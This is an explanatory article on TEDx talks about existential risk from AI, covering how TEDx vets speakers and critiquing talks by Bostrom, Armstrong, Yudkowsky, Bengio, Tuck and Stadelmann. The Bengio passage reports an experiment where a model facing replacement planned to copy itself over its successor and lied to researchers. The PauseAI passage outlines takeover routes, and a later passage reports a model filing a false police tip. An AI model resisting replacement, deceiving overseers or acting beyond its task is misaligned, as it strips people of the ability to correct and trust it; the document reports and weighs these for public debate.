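# TEDx Talks on Existential Risk from AI

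## How a TEDx event chooses and checks its speakers

TEDx talks on existential risk from AI are short public lectures, given at local conferences in the style of TED, which argue that advanced AI poses a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Much of the argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, and alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. Philosophers, AI safety researchers and advocates have given such talks since at least 2013. No full catalogue of the talks seems to exist, so any account of them relies on a sample.

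TED began in 1984 as a conference on technology, entertainment and design, and it put its first six talks online in 2006, according to Toastmasters' *How to Land a TED Talk*, a 2015 article by an organizer of TEDxPortland. TEDx followed in 2009, and according to TEDxZurich, its first event was TEDxUSC. TED says that volunteers plan TEDx events independently "under a free license from TED". New Hampshire Public Radio's *TED's Fight Against Bad Science* (2012) put the total at over 5,700 events by the end of that year. A counter on TED's website stood at 32,406 in February 2020. According to TED's standard description of itself, which Kean University's *About TED and TEDx* reproduces, there are thousands of TEDx events each year.

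Many of these events are small and young. On 2 May 2025 TED listed twelve events, including ones in Hanoi, Kuwait and Tampa. Five had university licences and five had youth licences, and only Tampa's was a standard city event. TED does not pick the speakers at any of them. In 2020 its account for the programme told a Twitter user, "We don't select speakers".

### From licence to line-up

To hold a TEDx event, one person who lives in the host city must apply to TED for a licence. Eventbrite warns in a guide for organizers that TED can take up to eight weeks to decide. According to TED's *Standard event*, the licence lasts 12 months and covers one event of no more than a day, with at most 100 guests unless the organizer has attended a qualifying TED conference. Universities have their own licence, and TED's *Event types* requires current students, faculty or staff to organize those events.

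TED's restrictions on the programme matter most for a talk about AI. Its April 2024 rules for organizers require speakers from several disciplines and forbid events with an agenda or a single topic. An event may not be part of another conference or carry another organisation's name beside its own. An AI safety institute therefore cannot hold a TEDx day about extinction or attach one to its annual meeting. One of its staff could still apply as an individual, build a varied programme and give one slot to a speaker on AI risk, but organizers may not speak at their own events. TED also bars sponsors from the stage and from any influence over the programme, and organizers may not pay speakers or charge them.

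Within these limits, the organizer chooses the speakers. TED's *Create a selection committee* recommends a group, which may decide by consensus, divide the programme among its members or give one person what TED calls "absolute power". TED's *Select your speakers + performers* tells the group to look for an idea before a person, and to check whether the idea can be described in about six words. The idea should need defending, "perhaps with an antagonist". A warning that AI could kill everyone fits that description rather well, but TED also wants local speakers whom few people have heard, and the better-known writers on the subject give much the same lecture in many cities.

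TED also advises organizers to be wary of open applications, which in its experience attract professional speakers "and, occasionally, fanatics". Many organizers accept them anyway. Jensen (2019), in *How Does the TEDxWinnipeg Committee Choose Our Speakers?*, describes a team that meets in late October to debate what the event needs, and that both invites speakers and calls for submissions. At the events described in Toastmasters' *The Big Red Dot*, curators with different specialties review a large number of written applications.

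The lead organizer of TEDxLeidenUniversity in 2022 and 2023 has described the process in advice meant to bring more speakers from effective altruism (EA) onto TEDx stages. EA is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, and it was a main early supporter of AI safety work. One Leiden speaker got in by finding the organizer on LinkedIn and sending a message with a link to a video of himself speaking. Perhaps two or three people tried this in all, and the others did not send a video. The organizer had heard that TEDx licences are not difficult to get. The organizer thought several EA talks at one event might break the rule on variety, but said that TED did not check the final line-up at Leiden and did not seem overly strict.

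This is one organizer's experience at one university, and the remark about licences is hearsay. A reader who had given six TEDx talks replied that organizers had approached them each time, mostly after seeing them speak elsewhere. The Leiden organizer estimated that leading an event took 4 to 12 months at 5 to 40 hours a week, and was unsure that the direct effect would justify the time.

### From script to YouTube

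For booked speakers, TED's speaker guide sets out a sequence of outline, script, slides and rehearsal. Many events assign a coach, and Briggs (2025), in *I've Given 3 TEDx Talks*, advises speakers to write and refine the talk closely with one. The Portland organizer noted in Toastmasters that smaller events may have no coach, that some events fall short of TED's guidelines, and that speakers have been embarrassed by the quality of their videos.

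Organizers are responsible for fact-checking talks at this stage. In advice current in June 2025, TED tells them to ask for an annotated script with a link to a source for each claim, and to read the sources, because they may not support what the speaker says. TED expects this to take between 2 and 12 hours. It suggests graduate students and local journalists as checkers, so a graduate student may be the main check on a claim about the end of the world.

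A TEDx speaker has at most 18 minutes. TED does not allow panels or audience questions during the stage sessions, so nobody in the room can challenge a weak step in the argument. This is one reason for speakers to follow TED's advice to address their talk's limitations and the arguments against it. TED often adds footnotes to talks on its own site, but it cannot easily do so on YouTube, where TEDx talks appear.

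The organizer must film every talk and submit the edited video to the TEDx channel through TED's uploader, and may not post it anywhere else. TED's *Video prep + production* requires at least two cameras. An organizer who thinks a talk broke the guidelines may withhold it, but must give the reasons to both TED and the speaker. If the organizer uploads it anyway, TED may add an editorial flag or decline to publish it.

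A longer, undated set of content guidelines lists the penalties. TED may ask for the speaker's references or for a new edit. It may publish a talk with an editors' note, hide it from search results or, in extreme cases, take it down, and the organizer's cooperation may affect future licences. TED also concedes there that it cannot watch every talk before publication, because there are too many, in too many languages. Earlier, in Why Evolution Is True's *TEDx’s guidelines for science and pseudoscience, and how to participate* (2013), Emily McManus, then editor of TED.com, said that there were about 300 new talks a week and that staff reviewed every video, with help from strangers who reported problems.

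### How the main stage differs

For the conferences it runs itself, TED takes nominations all year, including self-nominations, and its selection team researches the candidates and chooses the speakers. Staff work with the chosen speakers well in advance. TED doesn't pay these speakers a fee either, but it covers their travel and hotel, whereas a TEDx speaker may have to pay for both. Speaking on the main stage does not guarantee that TED will post the talk online, though the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 talk on superintelligence went online early. The next main conference, which TED (2026) has announced for San Diego in March 2027, has the theme "Our terrifying, exhilarating future".

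An applicant without a reputation can get from a TEDx event to the TED conference through TED's Idea Search. Michigan Public's *Cloe Shasha Brooks* (2021) profiles the curator who then ran the annual search and a worldwide pool of nominations. For the 2025 round, TED joined with nine TEDx organizers on six continents. Applicants sent a video of up to one minute. The TED and TEDx teams were to choose finalists and help them prepare talks for a regional event, after which TED would pick one speaker from each event for its 2026 conference in Vancouver. This gave TED's staff a part in choosing TEDx speakers, which they ordinarily leave to the organizers. The search also asked for ideas that were new to TED. By 2025 this requirement probably counted against a plain warning about superintelligence, since Yudkowsky had given one on TED's main stage two years earlier.

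Other TEDx speakers can hope that TED notices the recording. The Portland organizer compared TEDx to baseball's minor leagues, where the major leagues look for talent. TED's *Event production* warns that bad audio lowers a talk's chance of appearing on TED.com.

### The disputes of 2012 and 2013

TED's science rules took their present form after a series of embarrassments. Skeptic Ink complained in 2012 that TEDxValenciaWomen had portrayed women as prone to superstition and quackery, and linked the outrage among Spanish speakers to a letter that TED then sent to all organizers. Sandwalk's *TED Tries to Clean Up Its Act* (2012) reprinted the letter that December. In it, Lara Stein, the director of TEDx, and McManus told organizers: "It is your job, before any speaker is booked, to check them out". Organizers who ignored the warning signs could lose their licence.

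McManus told the astronomer Phil Plait, in Syfy's *TEDx Talks*, that people without scientific training find it intimidating to judge science on its merits, and that a confident speaker can easily talk them down. TED wanted to give them lists of the marks of good and bad science as basic tools, and to let them know that they had a right to be sceptical. The list of good marks, as the University of Waikato reproduced it, starts with claims that others can test and verify, followed by publication in a peer-reviewed journal.

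In April 2013 TED went further and withdrew TEDxWestHollywood's licence before the event took place. The Verge's *TED withdraws support for upcoming TEDx event* reported that TED had been in talks about the planned programme since December and had found no "mutually agreeable path" with the organizer, who meant to go ahead without the TEDx name. TED can evidently scrutinise a line-up closely once something has alarmed it, even if it never looked at Leiden's. The alternative-medicine author Deepak Chopra was among those who opposed the stricter line, and the neurologist Steven Novella answered him in The NESS (2013).

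TED has since made its rule on scientific credentials less specific, which matters for talks on AI. In a version of its *Content Guidelines* from April 2013 or later, TED wanted anyone making scientific claims to work for a university or hold a PhD or a comparable qualification. TED's later, fuller guidelines ask for "the right scientific qualifications" without naming any. Yudkowsky, who has no university degree, would have failed the older test on a plain reading, but under the newer wording an organizer can argue that he qualifies.

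### Forecasts of extinction and calls for a ban

Do the TEDx rules allow a speaker to tell an audience that superintelligence will probably kill everyone, and that governments should therefore ban it?

Taken literally, TED's science guideline would keep a forecast of extinction from AI off the stage. TED wants claims made in scientific language to be testable by experiment and backed by enough data to convince other experts, and no experiment can settle in advance whether a machine that nobody has built will cause extinction. But TED's fact-checking guide makes an exception for a speaker's own opinion, and its example is a prediction: "I think this will happen". The organizer must still evaluate the evidence behind the opinion.

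In effect, the speaker may make the forecast if it is clearly the speaker's own, but anything that supports it needs a source that the organizer can open. If the speaker cites a survey of AI researchers, the checker should find the survey and see who was asked. If the speaker describes an experiment in which an AI system deceived its testers, the checker should read how the researchers set it up. TED is especially suspicious of widely repeated figures that nobody can trace to a source, and a percentage chance of doom can easily become one.

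The organizer cannot look up whether the argument as a whole is respectable. TED suggests asking a professor in the field who has no connection with the speaker. That works well for a topic like perpetual motion, where experts agree. On extinction from AI, two professors may well give opposite answers, because some credible AI researchers think the danger is urgent and others think it is silly. TED's guideline against claims that credible scientists consider ridiculous depends on a consensus that this field does not have. TED has not settled the matter itself, either. AI is not on its list of topics to avoid, which includes the denial of human-caused climate change, or on its list of topics to handle with caution, which is about health.

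The rules restrict wording most. TED treats absolutes and missing counter-arguments as common faults, and its usual remedy is a weaker word. "AI could kill us, and here is why some researchers disagree" should pass. The journalist Jay Tuck's TEDx talk is a harder case because its title states that AI will kill us. A speaker who thinks extinction is close to certain may find the softer wording dishonest, but can still present that belief as a personal judgement and give the reasons. This restriction seems fair because nobody else may reply on stage.

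The call for a ban falls under TED's guideline on politics. TED forbids speakers to attack or promote parties, party platforms and political leaders, or to advocate violence, but it encourages them to discuss concrete problems and solutions. A speaker can therefore call for a ban on a technology, since that is a policy. If a party adopts the ban as part of its platform, the speaker could presumably still argue for it without mentioning the party, but TED does not spell this out. TED also rejects extremist positions and "us vs. them" language, so a speaker who casts the staff of AI companies as enemies of humanity is more likely to break the rules than one who explains how a treaty might work. In a reply to charges of bias, TED rules out "one-sided arguments". By that standard, the speaker should spend a minute or two on the drawbacks of a ban, such as delayed or lost medical advances.

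Speakers also may not plug their books or ask for funding, so an advocate who works for a campaign can urge the audience to support a ban but cannot ask for donations to the campaign. The guidelines do not mention petitions, so an organizer whose speaker wants to end by asking for signatures would do best to write to TED before the event.

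## What researchers and advocates have argued on TEDx stages

Nick Bostrom's "The end of humanity", a TEDxOxford talk that was online by March 2013, is one of the earliest TEDx talks on existential risk. University of Oxford students organised the event, and an investment firm sponsored it. According to the video's description, the students aimed to bring "the young minds of tomorrow's world" together with prominent people. Bostrom was a professor of philosophy at Oxford and the founding director of its Future of Humanity Institute, which studied the largest risks to humanity.

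According to 33rd Square's *The End of Humanity* (2013), Bostrom complained to the audience that academics had done very little work on human extinction compared with snowboarding or dung beetles. Stuart Armstrong, a colleague at the institute, made a similar comparison with Star Trek in an interview with The Next Web (2014). But counting papers on extinction can understate the relevant work, because people who work on arms control or vaccines may reduce the risk without ever using the word. Bostrom could answer that these specialists rarely ask whether anyone would survive the worst case. In 33rd Square's account, he asked only for more research, a modest request that suited students still choosing their subjects.

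### Why Bostrom ranks extinction above other disasters

33rd Square quotes Bostrom's claim that on many theories of value, even fairly small reductions in existential risk "have enormous expected value". The same sentence appears in the abstract of his 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, where he also gives numbers. Expected value here means the number of lives at stake multiplied by the change in the probability of losing them. Bostrom supposes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. If a life lasts about a century, there is room for 10¹⁶ future lives, or ten thousand trillion. Now suppose that a project lowers the probability of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻⁸. Then

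10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives,

so in expectation the project does as much good as saving 100 million people for certain.

These figures are also why Bostrom ranks extinction above disasters that are nearly as deadly. He draws on a comparison by the philosopher Derek Parfit. With a population of 8 billion, a war that kills 99% of people kills about 7.9 billion, and a war that kills everyone kills 80 million more, an increase of only about 1%. But the survivors of the first war can rebuild, and their descendants may still live most of those 10¹⁶ lives, which the second war would make impossible. On this view, the last 80 million deaths matter far more than all the others combined.

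There is still a case for trying to prevent extinction even if, as a listener may object, people who never exist lose nothing. That objection would remove the 10¹⁶ from the sum and again make extinction only slightly worse than a catastrophe with a few survivors. But in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) counts only people now alive and finds that cutting the risk by 0.1% would save over eight million lives in expectation. This figure is right only if 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point. If the risk is 10% and a project removes a thousandth of it, the figure is about 800,000, which is still a great many lives for one project.

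The probability is the weak point in both calculations. Nobody can measure whether a research institute lowers the risk of extinction by a thousandth, by a billionth or not at all, and with 10¹⁶ lives at stake even a baseless guess gives a huge answer. Some attempts to help may also make things worse. Bostrom's request for research partly avoids this problem, since research is how we would find out which projects help. Gowers reasoned similarly when he agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. He did not know how worried to be, but because the stakes were so high, he wanted as many people as possible to think seriously about the risk.

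### From extinction in general to superintelligence

AI seems to have had a small part in the Oxford talk. 33rd Square's summary of the argument does not mention AI, and the video's description introduces Bostrom as a thinker on human enhancement, nanotechnology and cloning. In his essay *The Future of Humanity*, he raises the question of whether machines will surpass biological intelligence alongside questions about population and quality of life. His first talk on TED's main stage, *A philosophical quest for our biggest problems* (2005), was about whether humans might alter their own nature.

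Bostrom's 2015 main-stage talk, by contrast, was entirely about superintelligence. *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (Haas, 2015) quotes its best-known passage, in which Bostrom says people tend to picture intelligence as a line with the village idiot at one end and the physicist Ed Witten at the other. His own line starts at zero and runs past a mouse and a chimpanzee, with the idiot and Witten almost side by side much further along. He said AI research would need many years to reach the mouse and many more to reach the chimpanzee, but a machine would cross the small gap between the idiot and Witten in "a few moments". It would then keep improving, because nothing makes Witten's level a natural stopping point. Bostrom went on to argue that such a machine's goals might diverge from ours and that people might be unable to control it once it existed, so they had to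 solve the problem of control beforehand.

Bostrom also reported that the AI experts he had polled thought human-level machine intelligence, meaning the ability to do almost any job as well as an adult human, had a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 or 2050. (Haas mistakenly gives these as dates for superintelligence.) In late 2026 no AI system could do almost every human job, but AI was proving theorems that had defeated the best mathematicians, so progress along Bostrom's line had been very uneven. Expectations had also changed a lot. In *The Problem* (2024, revised December 2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing alignment organisation, was unwilling to rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and said it would be "moderately surprised" if such AI were still two decades away.

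The programmer Maciej Cegłowski attacked Bostrom's argument in a lecture in Zagreb, Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016). He compared it with the work of physicists who checked, before the first atomic test, whether the bomb could set the atmosphere on fire. They could trust their answer because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. The fear of runaway intelligence rests on a chain of premises about minds, and Cegłowski doubted several of them. He objected, for example, that intelligence does not bring control, since even someone as brilliant as Stephen Hawking would have struggled to get an unwilling cat into a carrier. A defender of Bostrom can point out that cats still live largely where and how humans decide. The lack of comparable laws for minds weakens Bostrom's argument, but it also means that nobody can calculate a margin of safety.

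### Armstrong on the deadliest risk

Armstrong gave AI a much larger role in an undated talk for TEDxUNIC. In the abstract, *Existential risks and extreme opportunities*, he lists asteroids, engineered pandemics and AI among the existential risks, almost all of which researchers have neglected. He singles out AI as the least understood and potentially the deadliest, because AIs could be extremely powerful agents without sufficiently safe goals. Making those goals safe is a difficult philosophical and programming problem. If it is solved, humanity can expect a "dramatic abundance of health, wealth, and happiness".

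Armstrong wrote that AI, the least understood risk, is "potentially" the deadliest. This is easier to defend than calling it the deadliest outright, which would seem to require understanding it better. An asteroid strikes once, and a pandemic may miss people on an island or in a submarine, but a powerful agent whose goals conflicted with human survival could keep looking for survivors. One can therefore think that AI has the worst possible outcome while having very little idea how probable that outcome is.

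The speaker in a lecture listed on OxTalks, Oxford University's events site, objected that the usual stories of AI risk depend on a narrow, human-centred picture of intelligence, which tells us more about our own past than about the future of AI. This objection has some force against stories in which a machine wants power the way a dictator does, but less against Armstrong's argument, which requires only that a capable system pursue the wrong goal, even if it reasons very differently from us.

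In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) raises a harder problem for Armstrong's hopeful ending. He argues that the fundamental danger lies in the power superintelligence would confer and the dangerous technologies it would make easier to create. An obedient machine could be as deadly as a rogue one if the wrong person gave the orders. Nielsen adds that much alignment work, though well-intentioned, speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities, presumably because companies can build and sell more powerful systems once they can steer them. On that view, a student inspired by Armstrong's talk to work on safe AI might make the world more dangerous.

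Armstrong's side can partly answer this. A superintelligence that nobody can steer is dangerous whoever owns it, so somebody has to solve alignment eventually, and developers might train an aligned system to refuse to help cause a plague. But the owners would still decide what the system refuses. Alignment may be necessary for Armstrong's abundance, but it is hard to see how it could be sufficient, because the rest of the problem is political.

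### Votsis on political safeguards

In the undated abstract of his TEDx talk *Will Tomorrow be Another Day?*, the philosopher Ioannis Votsis starts from the premise that there are clear existential threats and that perhaps the greatest come from humanity-ending technologies of our own invention. He does not name AI, though it plainly belongs in this category. He concludes that the best way to deal with these threats is to add safeguards to the political process at the level of elected officials, parties and voters.

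Votsis doesn't specify the safeguards in the abstract, but one can see why he wants all three levels. A rule that binds officials does little if their party rewards them for ignoring it, and a party has little reason to care about a distant catastrophe if its voters don't.

Votsis anticipates the objection that such changes are radical and that people should not fix what isn't broken. He replies that with humanity-ending technologies, some changes have to come before it is too late. This is a good point, because countries usually improve their institutions after a failure, as they did when they tightened shipping rules after the Titanic sank, and nobody would be left to do that after extinction. But it shows only that waiting for proof is a bad policy, not that his changes are the right ones, and a botched reform of elections could do serious harm. Safeguards in one country also wouldn't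 stop a laboratory in another from building the technology, a problem that later advocates tried to address with a treaty.

### The argument since 2023

In March 2023 TEDxBoston held an event on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do anything a human mind can. TED's rules, published a year later, prohibit single-topic events. The organizers noted on the event's page, TEDxBoston's *Countdown to Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), that forecasters on the website Metaculus had moved their predicted date for "Weak AGI" from 2042 to 2027. The mood was largely hopeful. Each speaker had five minutes, and MIT Media Lab's *TEDxBoston* (2023) lists ethics, creativity, the enhancement of human intelligence, work, education and health as topics, but not extinction.

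Metaculus defined "Weak AGI" as a single system that could pass a handful of tests, including a school mathematics exam and a Turing test, in which the machine must pass for a person in conversation. By late 2026 the exam looked like a very low standard. According to Gowers, the Fields Medal winner Jacob Tsimerman gave up mathematical research that summer because he saw little future for the kind he enjoyed and feared that AI could kill everyone.

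Alignment researchers and campaigners may well have given many TEDx talks since 2023, but it is hard to say without a catalogue. Talks on other stages show how their argument has changed, and TEDx organizers have helped spread some of those talks. Eliezer Yudkowsky's main-stage TED talk in April 2023 is one example. According to *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a TEDx channel on YouTube posted a recording before TED did, probably by accident, and the recording was later removed.

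In a six-minute talk without slides, Yudkowsky said he had worked since 2001 on how to shape a powerful artificial mind "such that it does not kill everyone", and argued that the field had failed to solve the problem in time. He said that nobody understands in detail how modern AI systems produce their answers, yet companies are likely to build one that is smarter than humans, with no scientific consensus on how that could go well and no engineering plan for surviving it. He declined to predict how such a system would defeat humanity, just as a weak chess player cannot predict a strong player's winning moves. He called for an international ban on large training runs, the long computations that produce new AI models. To enforce it, he said, countries should track sales of AI chips and be willing to risk an armed conflict to destroy an unmonitored data centre.

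In ten years, speakers had gone from asking audiences for research to asking for a treaty backed by force. On a TEDx stage, the call for force might have broken TED's rule against advocating violence, although Yudkowsky could say that every law is backed by violence in the same sense. Another objection is that most agreements on trade, climate and disarmament work without any threat of war, because countries value good relations and can answer a breach in kind. Yudkowsky's position depends on the belief that one breach could kill everyone, leaving nobody to respond. Someone who expects a gradual series of smaller accidents can support a treaty with ordinary penalties.

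Yudkowsky's case was still mostly about machines that did not exist, but by 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio could point to the behaviour of existing systems. In *Transcript of The Catastrophic Risks of AI* (2025), from TED's main conference that April, Bengio says that the arrival of ChatGPT made him expect human-level AI much sooner. He recalls signing a letter that asked companies to pause, which none did, and then a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. For new evidence he cites experiments, including one in which researchers let an AI model learn that a newer version was about to replace it. The model made a plan to copy itself over the new version, then lied to the people who asked what had happened. TEDxTallinn's website carries a summary of the talk, *The catastrophic risks of AI*, which warns that AI models have already learned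 to deceive, cheat and preserve themselves.

Such experiments are weak evidence of how often a model would do this in ordinary use, because the researchers staged the situation. They placed news of the model's replacement where the model would find it and gave it the means to act, and no real replacement was at stake. The experiments are much better evidence against the older objection that a machine would never do such a thing unless somebody programmed it to. Bengio's remedy was also technical. He proposed a "Scientist AI", a system designed to understand the world without pursuing goals in it, which could also check the actions of less trustworthy systems.

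*AGI Safety*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, dates the shift from theory to practice rather earlier. Its speaker says that many theoretical problems became more concrete from 2016, as leading developers set up safety teams and academics took more interest. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* also describes a young field that grew from pure speculation into a rigorous discipline. If these accounts are right, Bostrom got much of the research he had asked for, and his joke about dung beetles is out of date.

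Campaigners have meanwhile become more certain. In November 2025 Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, spoke at an Oxford college to launch a local branch of PauseAI, a movement that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI. Bostrom had told Oxford students that extinction deserved study, but Miller's talk was titled *Why AI Will Cause Human Extinction* (2025). *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI*, on PauseAI's website, describes how this could happen. A superintelligence could use fake messages and calls to trick people into doing its work, or take over vehicles and weapons connected to the internet. It could also design a new virus and order it from a laboratory, or convince one nuclear power that another was about to attack.

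Such a list makes the danger easier to imagine, but it can lead listeners to think that blocking each route would make them safe. The campaigners actually argue that a sufficiently capable opponent would find a route nobody had listed. That argument depends on how capable the system is and whether its goals conflict with ours, and both conditions had already appeared in Armstrong's abstract. The word "will" in Miller's title is justified only if both are close to certain.

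By 2026 advocates were making this case to people with some influence over policy. Harvard Law School's *A Conversation with Nate Soares* (2026) announced a discussion with the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who argued in a bestseller with Yudkowsky that superintelligence would kill everyone on Earth. Speakers had cited the book in the US Congress and the House of Lords. In September, *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat* (Brumfiel, 2026) reported for American public radio that fears of AI wiping out humanity were surging. Tsimerman founded an institute for mathematical research on AI safety that month. According to Gowers, though, Tsimerman readily admits that something like an international treaty to slow AI would probably do far more for safety than better mathematics, especially in the short term.

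## Talks on AI danger by speakers from outside the field

Bostrom, Armstrong and Yudkowsky had all worked on AI risk for years before they lectured on it, but TEDx organizers do not require such experience. They have also booked a war correspondent who said that AI will kill us, an AI professor who thinks this fear comes from science fiction, and a finance student who worries that AI will make life too comfortable.

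### Tuck on weapons and control

Jay Tuck gave "Artificial Intelligence: it will kill us" at TEDxHamburgSalon in Germany. The recording probably went online on 31 January 2017, the date given in IslamiCity's *Artificial Intelligence* (2017). By July 2019 it had more than 2.7 million views on YouTube, according to *Artificial intelligence will kill us all, writer and speaker says* (2019), a notice from the American public radio station WVXU. Speakers Associates, the agency that takes bookings for Tuck, puts the figure above five million in *Jay Tuck*. The agency has a reason to round up, but the number is plausible for a video that has been online for almost ten years.

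Tuck is an American who went to Hamburg as a conscientious objector during the Vietnam War and stayed to work for German public television, for which he covered both Gulf Wars. He did research at US drone bases and the Pentagon for a book, *Evolution without us*, whose subtitle is "Will AI kill us?" The talk's title is the same question rephrased as a statement.

Tuck's factual claims are more modest than the title. According to WVXU, he describes how large technology companies, defence contractors and the US government work together on robots that could cause trouble for every side in future conflicts. The description of *Artificial intelligence* adds that companies and countries are competing to control AI, and that most current systems cannot explain themselves.

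These claims are fairly accurate. When the video appeared, Google owned Boston Dynamics, a maker of walking robots that had long received money from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Google had said it did not plan to become a military contractor, and it agreed to sell the firm in June 2017, so the partnership was looser than WVXU's summary suggests. But in April 2017 the Pentagon had started Project Maven, for which Google supplied software to identify objects in drone footage, until employee protests led the company to let the contract lapse. DARPA agreed with Tuck about explanations. In 2016 it invited proposals for "explainable AI" because the systems of the time could not explain their decisions to users.

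Tuck expressed the worry more broadly in Yellow Springs News' *Symposium to address artificial intelligence* (2019), saying that people were giving up responsibility every day and that AI needed limits. US weapons policy was somewhat more careful than this suggests. A 2012 Pentagon directive requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot.

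This worry about weapons differs from the alignment argument, though the two are easy to confuse because both can end with machines killing people. An army that sends robots against its enemies may get exactly what it wants. The robots need not be very intelligent, and whoever deployed them is to blame. In Armstrong's argument, the danger comes from a very capable system pursuing a goal that its makers did not intend, which it could do without controlling any weapons at first. The remedies also differ. A treaty against autonomous weapons would not stop a company from training a superintelligence to do office work, and a perfect solution to alignment would make military robots more obedient. The two worries overlap if an army arms a system whose decisions nobody can explain, since nobody may notice that its goals are wrong until it fires.

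Tuck comes closest to an argument about extinction in a remark that WVXU quotes: "There is no guarantee that we will always be Darwin's Darling." That is true, but the lack of a guarantee doesn't mean that AI will kill us. To support that conclusion, Tuck would need to show that machines are likely to compete with humans and win, and neither the Pentagon's contracts nor the opacity of present systems can show that.

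### Stadelmann on why AI is only a tool

The computer scientist Oren Etzioni made the opposite prediction at TEDxSeattle in November 2016, before Tuck's video appeared. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) lists his talk, "Artificial Intelligence will empower us, not exterminate us", in its bibliography. Thilo Stadelmann made a more technical case at TEDxZHAW in 2025. He directs the Centre for Artificial Intelligence at the Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW), so he works in AI but outside AI safety.

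In his published script, *How not to fear AI* (2025), Stadelmann explains machine learning with a program that tells cats from dogs. Its programmers collect labelled pictures and choose a function with adjustable parameters. They use the chain rule from school calculus to work out how each parameter affects the error, and change the parameters until the function fits the examples. The function then gives a probability,

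p(y | x₁, x₂),

where x₁ and x₂ are visual features of the picture and y is the label. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, has the same form:

p(xᵢ | xᵢ₋₁, xᵢ₋₂, …).

Here xᵢ is the next word or piece of a word, and the model estimates its probability given the words before it. The function has billions of parameters, which developers fit to a very large amount of text from the internet.

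Stadelmann concluded that such a model has learned what is plausible but has no concept of truth. He told a leading "reasoning" model that a surgeon, "who is the boy's father", cannot operate on the boy because the boy is his son, and asked who the surgeon was to the boy. After ten seconds the model replied that the surgeon was the boy's mother. That is the right answer to a well-known riddle about gender bias, which appears all over the web but does not say that the surgeon is the boy's father. The model also explained that the riddle plays on the assumption that surgeons are male. This should worry anyone who, like Tuck, hopes for AI that can explain itself. Stadelmann expected limitations of this kind to persist in "GPT 5, 6, 7".

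He thinks AI simulates selected parts of human behaviour by "cleverly interpolating between pre-recorded behaviour samples". He compares it to a DJ, who can produce music very well from other people's records but can't do everything a musician can. This is what he means when he says AI differs in kind from human nature. He therefore expects useful assistants that operate our computers, not a rival to humanity. According to ZHAW, he prefers the term "Extended Intelligence" because he sees AI as adding to human abilities rather than replacing them.

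But this conclusion does not follow from the formula, which describes the model's inputs and outputs but not what happens in between. One could write the same sort of probability for a brilliant mathematician's next word, and the best way to predict the next line of a correct proof may be to work out the mathematics. The word "interpolating" is also ambiguous. Strictly, it means filling in values between known points, and the first proof of a theorem does not obviously lie between two recorded proofs. If it only means making something new out of what one has learned, then human musicians and mathematicians interpolate too.

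Developers no longer rely on recordings alone. They train reasoning models partly by rewarding successful attempts at problems, so a model can find methods that no person wrote down.

By late 2026 the strict version of Stadelmann's claim looked untenable. That September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. A computer program also checked the Navier–Stokes proof. Such programs accept a step only if it follows logically from earlier steps, so a proof that merely sounded plausible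 would have failed.

Stadelmann could reply that the checker guarantees the truth here and the model still supplies only plausible guesses. This is a fair point about how the models work, and it suggests that they remain less reliable without a checker. But a model with a checker is still an AI system, and the danger depends on what that system can do. He could also say that the ideas came from people. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the Navier–Stokes method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. But that reply would not cover every case. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Scott Aaronson (November 2026) describes a new algorithm for a problem that had been open for decades. The three computer scientists who published it wrote that AI had "entirely generated" the main ideas.

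AI could be harmful even if it does differ in kind from human nature. Stadelmann opens with the chess champion Garry Kasparov, who in 1997 saw the computer Deep Blue make a strange move, mistook a software bug for higher intelligence and lost his nerve. Kasparov won that game but went on to lose the match. He may have lost because of nerves, but that cannot explain why chess programs now routinely beat calm grandmasters. Deep Blue had an advantage because it differed in kind from human players. It relied mainly on searching some 200 million positions a second, which no human can do, rather than on imitating recorded games.

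A later incident also counts against Stadelmann's assurance that agency "ultimately stays with us." *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (Fortune, October 2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders, which the company had not intended. The police marked the tip as spam. The incident was small, but a hammer cannot act on its own in this way.

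Stadelmann thinks the technology gives no reason for fear, and he blames the widespread fear of it on a group of philosophies popular in Silicon Valley. The AI ethicists Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for this group, which consists of transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Stadelmann says that these philosophies treat humans as information processors on decaying hardware, whom machines will soon overtake. He claims that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI research rested on this world view and "not on a single technical argument".

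That is too strong. The letter warned that not even the creators of the most powerful systems could understand, predict or reliably control them, which is a technical claim. Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks that Stadelmann explains, signed it. The origin of a belief also does not settle whether it is true, and Stadelmann has a world view of his own. He urges listeners to say "I am wonderfully made", which is nearly a line from Psalm 139, though he credits the sentiment to the drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In Livenet's *Künstliche Intelligenz* he dismisses as ridiculous the idea that AI could become conscious and exterminate humanity. Bostrom's and Armstrong's arguments do not require AI to be conscious, since a chess program can beat someone without feeling anything.

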